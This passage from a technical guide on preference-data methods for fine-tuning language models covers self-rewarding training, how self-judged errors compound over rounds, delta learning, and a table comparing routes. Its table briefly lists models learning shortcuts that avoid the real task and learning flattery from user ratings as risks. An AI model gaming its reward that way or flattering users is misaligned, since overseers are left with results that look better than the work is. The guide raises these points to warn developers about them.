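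"Self-Rewarding Language Models" trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on preference data that the model labelled itself. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.9% before any self-labelled data, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The average length of its responses more than doubled over the two rounds. These win rates don't correct for length, so part of the improvement may come from longer answers, which tend to score higher on the benchmark. The method still needed human work, since the first model had learned to answer and to judge from several thousand examples that people had written or ranked.

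Errors can compound because each round starts where the last one ended. Suppose the model's scores are 0.05 points too high for any library notice that opens with a needless greeting. With $\beta = 0.1$, fitting those scores multiplies the odds of a greeting by $e^{0.05/0.1}$, or about 1.65. If the bias stays the same and each round uses the latest model as its reference, four rounds multiply the odds by 7.4. A model that greeted readers in 20% of its notices before the first round would do so in 65% after the fourth.

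Good judgements also compound, which is why the win rate can rise at first. Once the easy improvements have been made, further training mostly reinforces errors. The model's own scores won't reveal this, because they contain the same errors. A separate judge model helps only if it has different biases, so the most reliable safeguard is to have people compare the new version with the previous one after each round.

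A cautious alternative is to have the model write the chosen responses but not judge which response is better. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter version. Its average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same responses lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but the method doesn't rely on scores the model assigns itself, which can drift from round to round.

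### Comparing the routes

The hours in the table are rough estimates for a narrow task. They cover only preparing the training data, not the testing that every route requires.

| Route | Data needed | Human hours | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published dataset | Existing pairs in the right language and field | 1–3, to read a sample | Wrong labels and other people's tastes |
| Pairs with a known winner | Prompts with an answer key, a test or a countable rule | 5–40, to collect prompts and write checks | A shortcut that avoids the real task, or loss of other abilities |
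| Delta learning | Prompts and two models of clearly different quality | 1–5, to choose prompts and check a sample | Bad habits that the stronger model has more often |
| KTO on user ratings | A product with enough users who agree to share their conversations | 2–10, to filter the ratings | Flattery, and ratings from an unusual minority |
| DITTO | About 5–10 good examples | 1–5, or less if the examples exist | Copying one writer's quirks |
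| Self-rewarding training | Prompts and a model that can already judge | 1–5 for prompts, but far more if the model must first learn to judge | Errors that grow with each round |
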